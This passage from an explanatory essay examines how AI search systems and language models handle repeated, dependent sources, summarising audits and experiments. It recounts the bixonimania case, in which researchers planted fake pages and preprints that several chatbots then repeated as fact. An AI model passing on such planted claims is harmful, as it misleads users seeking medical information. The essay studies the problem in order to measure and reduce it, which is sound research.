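All of these can change the conclusion. If one favourable and one unfavourable trial are equally reliable, the probability that the supplement works is 0.5. If the unfavourable trial has a reliability of 0.9, the probability falls to 0.17, however many articles repeat the favourable one. If the trials are equally reliable but the newspaper's journalist checked the favourable study and had a 50% chance of catching a false result, the probability is 0.67. Goldman similarly concludes that a smaller group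 of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

Links between origins are the hardest to see, because separate teams may share only a questionnaire or a funder. Friedberg and colleagues, whose 1999 research Goldman cites, compared published reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits. Companies may have sponsored more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But a reader who learns that the supplement's maker paid for all four favourable trials should no longer treat them as independent.

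A summary can include some of this information in little space. If the unfavourable trial was the larger one, a 24-word summary of the one-study case could read: "One trial found that the supplement improves sleep and a larger one found no benefit. Four of the five articles report the favourable trial." A few more words would be enough to add who paid for each trial and whether any of the four authors had checked the result.

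## How one source can stand behind many answers

Sources often lose their independence before any model reads them. News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their stories to other outlets, so thirty newspapers can carry one reporter's account of a trial. A university sends one press release to hundreds of journalists, and many of their articles contain the same quotation from the same scientist. Pages also cite each other in circles. For example, a health site might give a dose for a supplement without naming a source. An online encyclopedia cites the health site, and the health site later adds the encyclopedia as its reference. Both pages now have a citation, but neither citation leads to any research on the dose.

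When many pages repeat one source, an AI system can retrieve several of them for the same answer. Search systems score pages partly by how well their text matches the query. Near-copies match about equally well, so a system that selects one will tend to select others. Even a random choice favours a text with many copies. Suppose the web has 50 pages on a supplement. Forty repeat one favourable trial, and each of the other ten reports its own unfavourable trial. The trials are ten to one against the supplement, but a system that picks five pages at random will on average take four that favour it. In 31% of cases, all five pages will repeat the favourable trial, and the model will have no unfavourable results to summarise.

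It is unclear how often this happens on the real web. The large audits of AI search count and classify the sites that summaries cite, but they don't trace where each page got its information, which is much harder.

### What audits of AI search have measured

In the largest audit, Aral and colleagues ran the same set of about 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, collecting 2.8 million results from 243 countries. They found that AI Overviews had less "response variety" than ordinary results in every category of query.

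To measure variety, they used a language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A piece was one sentence or bullet point in an AI Overview, or the extract shown under a link in ordinary results. The distance between two pieces is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 when the meanings match and grows as they differ more. Variety is the average distance over all pairs. For example, a summary of three sentences whose pairwise distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 has a variety of 0.4.

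This measures how much a reader's information varies, but it can't show whether the sources are independent. Sentences that one model wrote as a single answer will resemble each other more than extracts from ten unrelated sites. Four trials that reach the same result would also score low, and four rewrites of one press release could score high if each emphasized a different detail.

Aral and colleagues also found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the thousand most popular sites and less often to less-visited ones. The Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones, according to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets. But the ratings covered only about a fifth of the sites, and the "low" group included all sites rated medium.

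A later audit conflicts with Aral and colleagues' finding on popularity. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries in December 2025 to Google Search and to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Sites among the thousand most popular made up 37.8% of the ordinary results, about 36.5% of the AI Overviews' sources and 27.9% of Gemini's. The gap was wider for the top link, which led to one of those sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search and 40.0% in AI Overviews. The two audits used different popularity rankings, queries and countries, any of which might explain the conflict. Aral and colleagues' own supplement also complicates their finding, because 23.3% of AI Overview domains were missing from a list of the million most popular sites, compared with 21.2% of domains in ordinary results.

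Grossman and colleagues found a small difference in source credibility, in the same direction as Aral and colleagues found. For questions about US politicians, 11.4% of rated AI Overview sources had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search.

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real queries to Google and to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with web search turned on. The table compares their counts with those of Grossman and colleagues. Overlap is the number of sources two systems share, divided by the number of different sources across both lists.

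| | Huang and colleagues | Grossman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources per AI Overview | 7.0 on average | 9.2 on average |
| Sources per chatbot answer | 3 (median, GPT-4o-mini) | 9.7 on average (Gemini) |
| Ordinary results per query | 9–10 | 8.8 on average |
| What the overlap compares | Each system's 100 most-cited sites | Pages for the same query |
| Overlap, AI Overviews and ordinary results | 68% | 18% |
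| Overlap, chatbot and ordinary results | 25% | 16% |
| Overlap, chatbot and AI Overviews | 24% | 11% |

The 68% and 18% figures are compatible because Google's two systems draw on many of the same sites overall but mostly select different pages for any one question. If two lists of about nine pages overlap by 18%, they share fewer than three pages.

None of these figures measures how many independent origins the cited pages have. Nine sources can all be copies of one original, and so provide less independent support than three separate trials. Citing less popular sites doesn't ensure independence, because obscure blogs can all rewrite one article while popular sites each do their own reporting. Low overlap doesn't ensure it either, because an AI Overview and Gemini could cite entirely different pages that all go back to one press release. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini cited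 Reuters for 5% of queries and the Associated Press for 4%. When such an answer also cites a newspaper that reprinted the agency's story, both links lead to the same reporting.

A list of links can hide how few of the linked pages make the claim. Grossman and colleagues describe an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua before the match took place. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account, contained the claim.

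### The invented disease

People can rarely prove that agreeing sources go back to one origin. The bixonimania case is clearer than most because the person who started it kept track of what she had invented.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how claims get from the web into AI systems. In early 2024 she and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about bixonimania, an invented condition that supposedly darkens the skin around the eyes of people who spend too long in front of screens. As she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she left obvious clues. She gave the lead author, surnamed Izgubljenovic, a full name that translates as "the Lying Loser", thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in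 the acknowledgements, and wrote in the methods section that the entire paper was made up.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, opens more soberly. Its abstract introduces "a recently identified dermatological condition" and a randomised trial with fifty participants. A system that gives the model only a short extract from each page could easily leave out the confession.

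In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. The second preprint did not appear until 6 May, so these answers must have come from the blog posts or the first preprint. The chatbots probably found those pages through live search, since new pages normally take months to reach a model through training.

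That November, the claim appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients in India with dark skin around their eyes. Citing the second preprint, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and added that research on the mechanism was under way.

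| Date | Apparent source | Origin of its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Two blog posts | Invented by Osmanovic Thunström's team |
| Spring 2024 | Two preprints | Invented by the same team |
| From April 2024 | Answers from Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT | The planted pages |
| November 2024 | A paper in a medical journal | The second preprint |

Someone who looked the disease up in 2025 could have counted two blog posts, two preprints, a journal article and three chatbots as sources, but all eight originated in the same fiction. The journal article would have been especially persuasive because it also contained real data about screens. Its patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild darkening. This is evidence of a link between screens and dark circles, not of a separate disease, but a reader could easily take it as confirmation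 that the disease exists.

Peer review can make a journal article more than a repetition of its source. Here, however, the authors and reviewers accepted a claim without noticing that its source was openly labeled as invented, so their acceptance added no evidence that the claim was true.

It is less clear how the authors came across the preprint. Osmanovic Thunström told the fact-checking network SEE Check that they had "probably asked AI" for rare conditions to include and then not read the reference it gave them. If she is right, a chatbot supplied the reference for the journal article, which then became a source for chatbots. She also believes that the citation made AI systems treat the disease as more real, but nobody measured this. SEE Check notes that further papers could have cited the article and looked like independent support. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, and the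 preprint server withdrew the second preprint as fabricated on 10 April.

The case proves that the whole chain can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it does. Bixonimania was a new word, so someone who searched for it in early 2024 could have found only the planted pages. Those pages had less influence when other pages were also relevant. When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms without naming the disease, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out.

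### Checking one assistant against another

A reader who doubted Copilot's answer about bixonimania in April 2024 could have asked Gemini, and Gemini would have confirmed it. The two assistants come from different companies, but both answers relied on the same hoax.

Assistants can share an error for several reasons. Those that search the web can retrieve the same pages, or different copies of one story. The models behind assistants also learn from much of the same text. Osmanovic Thunström names Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, as a main source of training data for most language models. If many pages in such an archive repeat a mistake, it can end up in models from several companies. Developers also reward similar kinds of answers during training, and some train on text written by another company's model, which can pass on that model's mistakes.

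*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, measures how much models' errors overlap. Kohli asked nine models from seven companies to decide, for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label most of them had chosen.

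The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, with the same error rates, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one pair.

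Hard questions cause shared errors, so Kohli accounted for difficulty by grouping the pairs by how much the human labellers disagreed. On this dataset, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent models would have had. People's mistakes were also more independent than the models' mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per pair were worth four to six independent ones.

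Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Two models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent models, compared with 2.18 for the original nine. Asking the nine to reason step by step reduced that 2.18 to 1.94.

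The "right" answer here is only a majority opinion, and some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the effective number was also low, at 1.99, in a test with fixed answers, where the models had to pick the better of two responses. Two further sets of sentence puzzles gave 2.35 and 2.48.

Kohli cites two 2025 studies with similar findings. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models and found that, on some tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had guessed at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended questions, which have no single right answer.

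These results come from nine models that answered without searching the web, and several of them are now well behind the best models. An assistant that searches may find a page that corrects a mistake other assistants make, or it may find the same misleading page they did. The low overlap between the pages that Google's systems select suggests that assistants often read different documents, but not that those documents have different origins.

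### When agreement between assistants is still evidence

Agreement between models is weak but useful evidence. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas a single model was right about 68% of the time on average. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A reader who saw that all nine agreed therefore had good reason to become more confident. But nine independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong, so a reader who treated the models as independent would be too confident.

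The 90.9% figure is close to what two independent judges would achieve. If each judge is right 68% of the time, the three labels are equally common, and errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, then two judges who agree are right about 90% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to a reader who asks two assistants whether the supplement works. Suppose each is right on 80% of such yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, they would be right 94% of the time when they agreed. Now suppose the second assistant is also wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, a correlation of 0.5. Out of 100 questions, both are then right on 72, both are wrong on 12, and they disagree on 16. When they agree, they are right 86% of the time, so the second assistant's agreement should raise the reader's confidence from 80% to 86%.

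In this example, the second assistant is most useful when it disagrees with the first. They disagree on 16 questions and each is right on eight of them, so a reader who was 80% confident in the first answer should lower that confidence to 50% and look for better evidence.

Asking the same assistant again is usually a poorer check because the model, its training and most of the pages it uses are the same. When Grossman and colleagues ran identical queries twice, the two sets of AI Overview sources overlapped by 66%. A different answer is a useful sign that the first was unstable, but the system may give the same answer twice only because it made the same mistake both times.

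How much a second assistant adds depends on what it could have found that the first did not. If Copilot bases its answer on one sleep trial and Gemini on another, with different volunteers and a different research team, the reader has learned of two trials. If both rely on the same newspaper story about one trial, Gemini's agreement shows at most that Copilot read the story correctly. An assistant can also add something without a new source, for example by recalculating a trial's result from its published data and confirming the reported benefit. This requires doing the calculation, because an assistant that only repeats the trial's conclusion would agree even if the arithmetic were wrong.

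## How language models count repeated reports

Retrieval can give a model four rewritten reports of one trial and a single page that disagrees with them. When the model writes an answer, it may count the rewrites as four findings or as one. Six papers from 2026 offer evidence on which it does, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### When repetition settles a conflict

When two claims are equally plausible, many models favour the one that appears twice. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models with downloadable weights on 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, companies and places. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the subjects were invented, the model could not have learned the answer in training.

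To measure a preference for one kind of source, the researchers first recorded the probability a model gave to an answer when neither table named a source. Then they added a source to each table and recorded the probability again. For example, if an answer's probability rises from 50% to 65% when its table is attributed to a government agency and the other table to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. They tested every pair in both orders because models also tend to favour a table based on its position. Most models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom.

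The researchers then set one government agency against social media users who agreed with each other, and varied the number of users and the number of tables separately.

| Social media side | Users | Copies of the table | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table under two users' names | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from one user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

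All 13 models switched their preference from the agency to social media when the table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. They still preferred the agency when a single copy appeared under two names. The number of copies mattered far more than the number of sources. Models could therefore give too much weight to repeated reports and too little to separate findings. For example, a page that mentions two separate trials in one sentence might get less weight than two pages that repeat one trial.

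Instructing models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training a copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B. They gave the copy a pair of tables with one repeated, and trained it to match the probabilities that the unchanged model gave without the repetition. Combined with a prompt to consider the sources, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction, from 45.9 points to 9.6, came when one table was from a government agency and the other had no source. In that case, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

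The improvement carried over to kinds of source that were absent from the training examples, which contained only newspapers and private individuals. But the trained model also treated two users with a table each more like two users above a single table. This change helps if the second user copied the first, but hurts if each of them had checked the fact.

### Repeats that change almost nothing

In another experiment, exact repeats had hardly any further effect on two of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a wrong result from a calculator, and repeated the calculator's message up to eight times. They measured how far the log odds shifted towards the wrong result. Eight independent messages of equal strength should shift the log odds eight times as far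 as one. In Llama-3.1-8B the shift was 15.5 after one message and 14.9 after eight. Gemma-4-E4B had the largest proportional rise, from 22.6 to 28.6.

A different second message, such as a user's sentence after the calculator's report, did change the answer further, but if it agreed with the first message, it added less than the first had. Discounting an exact repeat makes sense here, since a calculator that makes an error once will make it again. But a repeat may also have had little room to change the answer, because in every model one message had already multiplied the odds of the wrong result by more than two million.

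Exact copies also had little effect in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, by Ross, van der Vegt, Koopman and colleagues (2026). (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing an answer from retrieved documents.) They asked four models 1,900 questions about fictional events and supplied one to five documents containing the answer. Llama-3.1-8B was right 72.6% of the time with one document and 72.1% with five copies of it.

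Llama-3.1-8B followed repetition in one experiment and ignored it in the other two. All three experiments repeated text word for word, so neither the model nor the form of the copies can explain the difference. A better explanation is how much repetition could still change the model's answer. Schuster and colleagues gave the model two evenly matched claims and little other information, so a second copy could change its answer. In the fictional-event questions, no document supported a rival answer, and in the arithmetic problems, a single message was usually enough. A search on a disputed question, where pages contradict each other, looks more like the experiment by Schuster and colleagues.

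### Paraphrases and separate documents

Web pages that repeat a story often reword it. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested the effect of rewording with GroupQA, a collection of 15,058 web documents that argue for either side of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory.

Naphade first recorded each model's answer without any documents, then supplied up to ten passages that contradicted it. The passages either came from different web pages or were paraphrases of one passage, which another model had written. The table gives the share of answers that changed and the average number of passages needed to change them.

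| Model | Changed by different passages | Changed by paraphrases | Different passages needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.3 | 2.0 |

With only one or two passages, different passages changed more of Llama-3.1-70B's answers than paraphrases did. As the number of passages grew, paraphrases changed more. A reader who weighed evidence correctly would show the reverse pattern.

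Naphade's results do not establish that models prefer repetition to independent evidence. Naphade removed web addresses and publication dates, so the models had little evidence that the different passages came from different places. The study also did not check whether those passages had separate origins. The quality of the passages may also matter. An automated rater classed three quarters of the documents as weak, so ten different passages will often mix good arguments with poor ones, while ten paraphrases of a good passage are all good.

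The advantage of paraphrases also shrank when the model began with one passage on each side. Llama-3.1-70B then gave more weight to different passages than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still favored paraphrases. With the tables, however, repetition was decisive for the same Llama model when the sources conflicted. The results may differ because a second table contained nothing new, even when it came from a second user, whereas a different web passage usually brings another argument. Repetition may matter most when the documents give the model no other reason to prefer one claim.

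Ross and colleagues found no general benefit from paraphrases. Llama-3.1-8B answered 71.6% of questions correctly with five paraphrases of a document, about the same as with one original. With five documents of different kinds (a news story, a blog post, a social media post, a company text and an encyclopedia entry), it answered 87.8% correctly. They conclude that the diversity of the documents caused the gain, but some of it may have come from the encyclopedia entry in every set of five, since the model answered 84.6% correctly with an entry alone.

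The two results are compatible because Ross and colleagues tested whether a model could find an answer that every document supported, while Naphade tested whether a model would give up an answer it already had. Five versions of a story can make a model more likely to accept it without making its content any clearer.

### Recognising a shared origin and using it

A model that counts copies of a report as separate findings may have failed to detect their shared origin, or may have detected it without adjusting for it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested each possibility separately in 13 models, using 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports.

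In the researchers' clearest example, two sources disagree, and the prompt states that one was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked which source had the better record to test whether the model recognized the difference. To test whether it used that difference, they asked in a separate conversation which claim had more support, then swapped the two records and asked again. Qwen3.8-27B picked the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices between the claims. GPT-6 Sol always picked the better record, and its choices reversed completely with the swap.

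The same gap appeared for independence. The main test compared reports from one original record with reports from separate records, while varying the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence. A second test changed one thing at a time. It began with a single report, repeated it, then had a second speaker pass on the same record, then gave the second speaker a separate record. The last three columns show how many percentage points each step added to the one before. A negative number means choices moved the other way.

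| Model | Origins identified | Independence, main test | Report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 70.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.4% | 55.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.2% | 18.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 8.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 0.7 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
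| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0.4 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

GPT-5.4 barely responded to repeats but responded strongly to a separate record, much as the theory of dependence recommends. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to both. A repeat from a second speaker moved its choices by 27 points in total, and a separate record added only another 27. Qwen3.8-27B always identified where the reports came from, but in the main test this made almost no difference to its choices.

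GPT-6 Sol also ignored independence in the main test but responded strongly to it in the second. This is probably because track records alone moved its choices by 94 points in the main test, leaving little room for independence to have an effect. The weight a model gives to independence is therefore not fixed, and a single experiment can't measure it.

Zhang and colleagues also changed how much weight the models gave a fact without adding new information. In two of the Qwen models, arranging the facts by source instead of in prose increased the effect of a separate record by about ten points. In a smaller Qwen model, adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised that effect from 36 to 58 points.

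Other experiments found similar gaps. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models proposed solutions to logic puzzles and asked them, in separate trials, to check the solutions and to solve the puzzles. When solving, the models adopted at least 93% of the wrong solutions they had rejected when checking. A model's own account of its evidence can also be unreliable. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would most change its answer, and it identified the right one for only 26% of questions. A summarising model could therefore report correctly that four articles describe the same trial when asked about them, but still treat them as four findings in its summary.

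### What three reports from one source are worth

Judging whether a model gives repeated reports too much or too little weight requires knowing the correct weight. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* calculates that weight for a simple case in which two sources each give three yes-or-no reports.

For the supplement, each source could be a set of trial data that three teams analyse separately. The data point to the right answer with some probability, and each team has some chance of misreading them. In all four versions of the case, each report is right 65% of the time, but the versions divide the errors differently between the data and the teams. Dependence is the correlation between one team being right and another being right when both analyse the same data. The last column assumes an even prior and three teams that agree.

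| Dependence | Data are right | A team misreads the data | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.00 reports | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.70 reports | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.27 reports | 0.688 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.00 report | 0.650 |

The weights follow from Bayes' rule. Take a dependence of 0.3, and suppose all three teams report that the supplement works. If it does work, either the data were right and all three teams read them correctly, or the data were wrong and all three misread them. The probability of three favourable reports is then

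0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

If the supplement doesn't work, the data are right with the same probability of 0.749 but now point to no, so the two weights change places:

0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

The three reports together have a likelihood ratio of 0.387/0.135, or about 2.87. One report alone has a ratio of 1.86, and three independent ones would have 1.86³, or about 6.4. Since 2.87 equals 1.86 raised to the power 1.70, the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones. The formula for numerical estimates would give 1.88 independent reports.

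If two teams say yes and one says no, the three reports together are worth exactly one yes at any level of dependence below 1. At 1, the teams have the same data and can't disagree. Dependence therefore reduces the value only of reports that agree, which are the most likely to impress a reader.

### Why counting each source once can help or harm

A simple remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. The same study tested this on four models, with 744 simulated cases at each level of dependence. Each prompt gave a prior probability and all six reports, and asked for the probability of a yes. One version also told the model to use only each source's earliest report and ignore the other two.

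The table shows how far the models' probabilities typically were from the correct ones, in percentage points. The figures are square roots of the study's average squared errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol share rows because their results were almost identical.

| Model and prompt | Dependence 0 | Dependence 0.3 | Dependence 0.6 | Dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, no instruction | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
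| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, count once | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no instruction | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, count once | 21 | 16 | 11 | 3 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not need the instruction, and following it perfectly made them worse at every level of dependence except 1. With no dependence, three agreeing reports should raise an even prior to a probability of 0.865, but a model that discards two of them reaches only 0.65.

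When three reports came from one source, Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The instruction is meant to correct this error, and it removed nearly all of it. When the reports were independent, Haiku 5.5 overcounted only slightly, so the instruction did more harm than good by making it discard two thirds of the evidence.

GPT-6 Luna tended instead to stay close to the prior probability and give the reports too little weight. With no dependence, the instruction reduced its typical error from 28 points to 25, even though the model gave the answer the instruction called for in only 165 of 744 cases. In 164 of those cases, that answer was the prior. So checking whether a model follows an instruction is a poor way to find out whether the instruction helps.

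Part of the harm comes from keeping each source's earliest report, which may disagree with its other two. With no dependence, a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have an error of 21 points, and counting the majority of each source's three reports once would reduce that to 14. The researchers also tried a gentler note, which explained that copies add nothing and that different reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it also helped much less where help was needed. Under full dependence, Haiku's typical error fell only from 18 points to 17.

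### What the prompts revealed about the sources

The near-perfect results of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol depended on information that a search engine doesn't have. The prompts in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* labelled each report with its source and stated how reliable each report was and how strongly the reports depended on one another. With these labels, the two models gave practically the same answer whether a repeated report was an exact copy or a paraphrase. Naphade's paraphrases had no such labels, which may be one reason models counted them so heavily.

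When given exact figures for dependence, both models matched the exact answer in all 998 cases. The researchers later replaced those figures with one of four verbal descriptions of how strong the dependence was, and Opus 5.5 then matched the exact answer in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. This drop was to be expected, because the exact answer depends on figures the models no longer received. Opus still gave three agreeing reports a reasonable weight, 1.86 instead of 1.70. But even this version told the models how dependent the reports were. A blogger who rewrites a health site's article may not name the site, and no web page gives the correlation between its errors and those of other pages.

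A repeated report can influence a model even when the text shows that both copies come from the same source. Schuster and colleagues put the same username above both copies of a table, and the second copy still changed the models' preferences. Their models were mostly older and smaller than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning. Written reasoning may matter a good deal when the task is a calculation. When a changed prompt led Haiku 5.5 to write far less before its answer, it matched the exact probability in 75 of 998 cases instead of 375. In Naphade's experiment, where the models had no figures to calculate with, reasoning step by step barely changed their answers.

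None of the six papers tests a model from late 2026 on several ordinary web pages that repeat one story without saying so. To give such pages the right weight, the model would first have to detect that they share an origin, perhaps because they quote the same scientist or report the same number of volunteers.

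## How hedges and disagreement drop out of the wording

Even when a model has worked out how many trials lie behind its documents, its summary can leave that information out. The summary can also omit hedges (words or phrases that mark uncertainty, such as "may" or "in one study"), the limits of a finding, sources that disagree, and the name of whoever made a claim.

In the one-study case, four of the five articles repeat a single favourable trial, and the fifth reports a trial that found no benefit. Suppose the favourable trial lasted four weeks and included only adults over 60. The table starts with a careful summary and removes one thing at a time.

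| Removed | Sentence that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Researchers at one university report that the supplement may have helped adults over 60 fall asleep sooner in a four-week trial, but another trial found no benefit. |
| The hedge | Researchers at one university report that the supplement helped adults over 60 fall asleep sooner in a four-week trial, but another trial found no benefit. |
| The limits | Researchers at one university report that the supplement improves sleep, but another trial found no benefit. |
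| The dissenting source | Researchers at one university report that the supplement improves sleep. |
| Who said it | Research shows that the supplement improves sleep. |

Every edit makes the sentence shorter, and a link to any of the four favourable articles would still support the last version. But a 30-year-old who reads that version sees a claim about everyone, although the trial included only older people. The last edit also replaces one team with "research", which sounds like several teams.

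### Tentative words in search answers

Huang and colleagues compared both the sources and the language of the answers to their 11,000 queries. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered without searching the web. Their share was 40% lower when the same model searched, and 60% lower in Google's AI Overviews. The share of words of certainty, such as "always", fell too, but less, so the ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49 in both search systems.

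For GPT-4o-mini, the change is partly due to length. Its answers contained about two tentative words with or without search, but averaged 140 words with search and 87 without. AI Overviews averaged 83 words and contained fewer than one tentative word.

The comparison is with a model that had read no sources, so these figures do not show that the search systems deleted hedges from their sources. A "perhaps" is less warranted when a model has just looked up a date than when it relies on memory. AI Overviews also run on a different company's model, so search may not explain all of the 60%. On technology questions, AI Overviews hedged 64% less than GPT-4o-mini with search, but the two hardly differed on education, history and business.

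### Whether hedges survive a summary

A direct test requires comparing a summary with its source, as *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) does for 1,200 medical documents. In these documents, doctors use phrases such as "possible pneumonia" to tell colleagues how strong the evidence is. Software marked 9,184 such phrases and sorted them into five levels of certainty. Three models then summarised the documents for another clinician, with or without an instruction to preserve uncertain statements.

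| Model | Kept the level, no instruction | Kept the level, instruction | Made it definite, no instruction | Made it definite, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |

The percentages cover only the conditions that a summary still mentioned. Without the instruction, summaries mentioned about half of them. The models made a statement less certain than the original in only about 2% of cases.

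About a third of the marked phrases were firm denials such as "no evidence of", so the table does not measure hedges alone. Two medically trained reviewers also judged only 82% of a sample of the software's labels correct. The labels were the same in both conditions, so neither problem explains the improvement under the instruction. Even with the instruction, the models turned about a quarter of the marked statements into definite ones.

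### Findings that grow broader

A summary can keep a hedge and still lose the limits of a finding. "The study suggests that the supplement improves sleep" is tentative, but it no longer mentions age or four weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

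- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events" (linguists call this a *generic*);
- put a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied;
- recommended an action.

One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

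Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained one, first with a plain summary request and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
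| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

An instruction to avoid inaccuracies had the opposite effect on every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one, but they did not test this.

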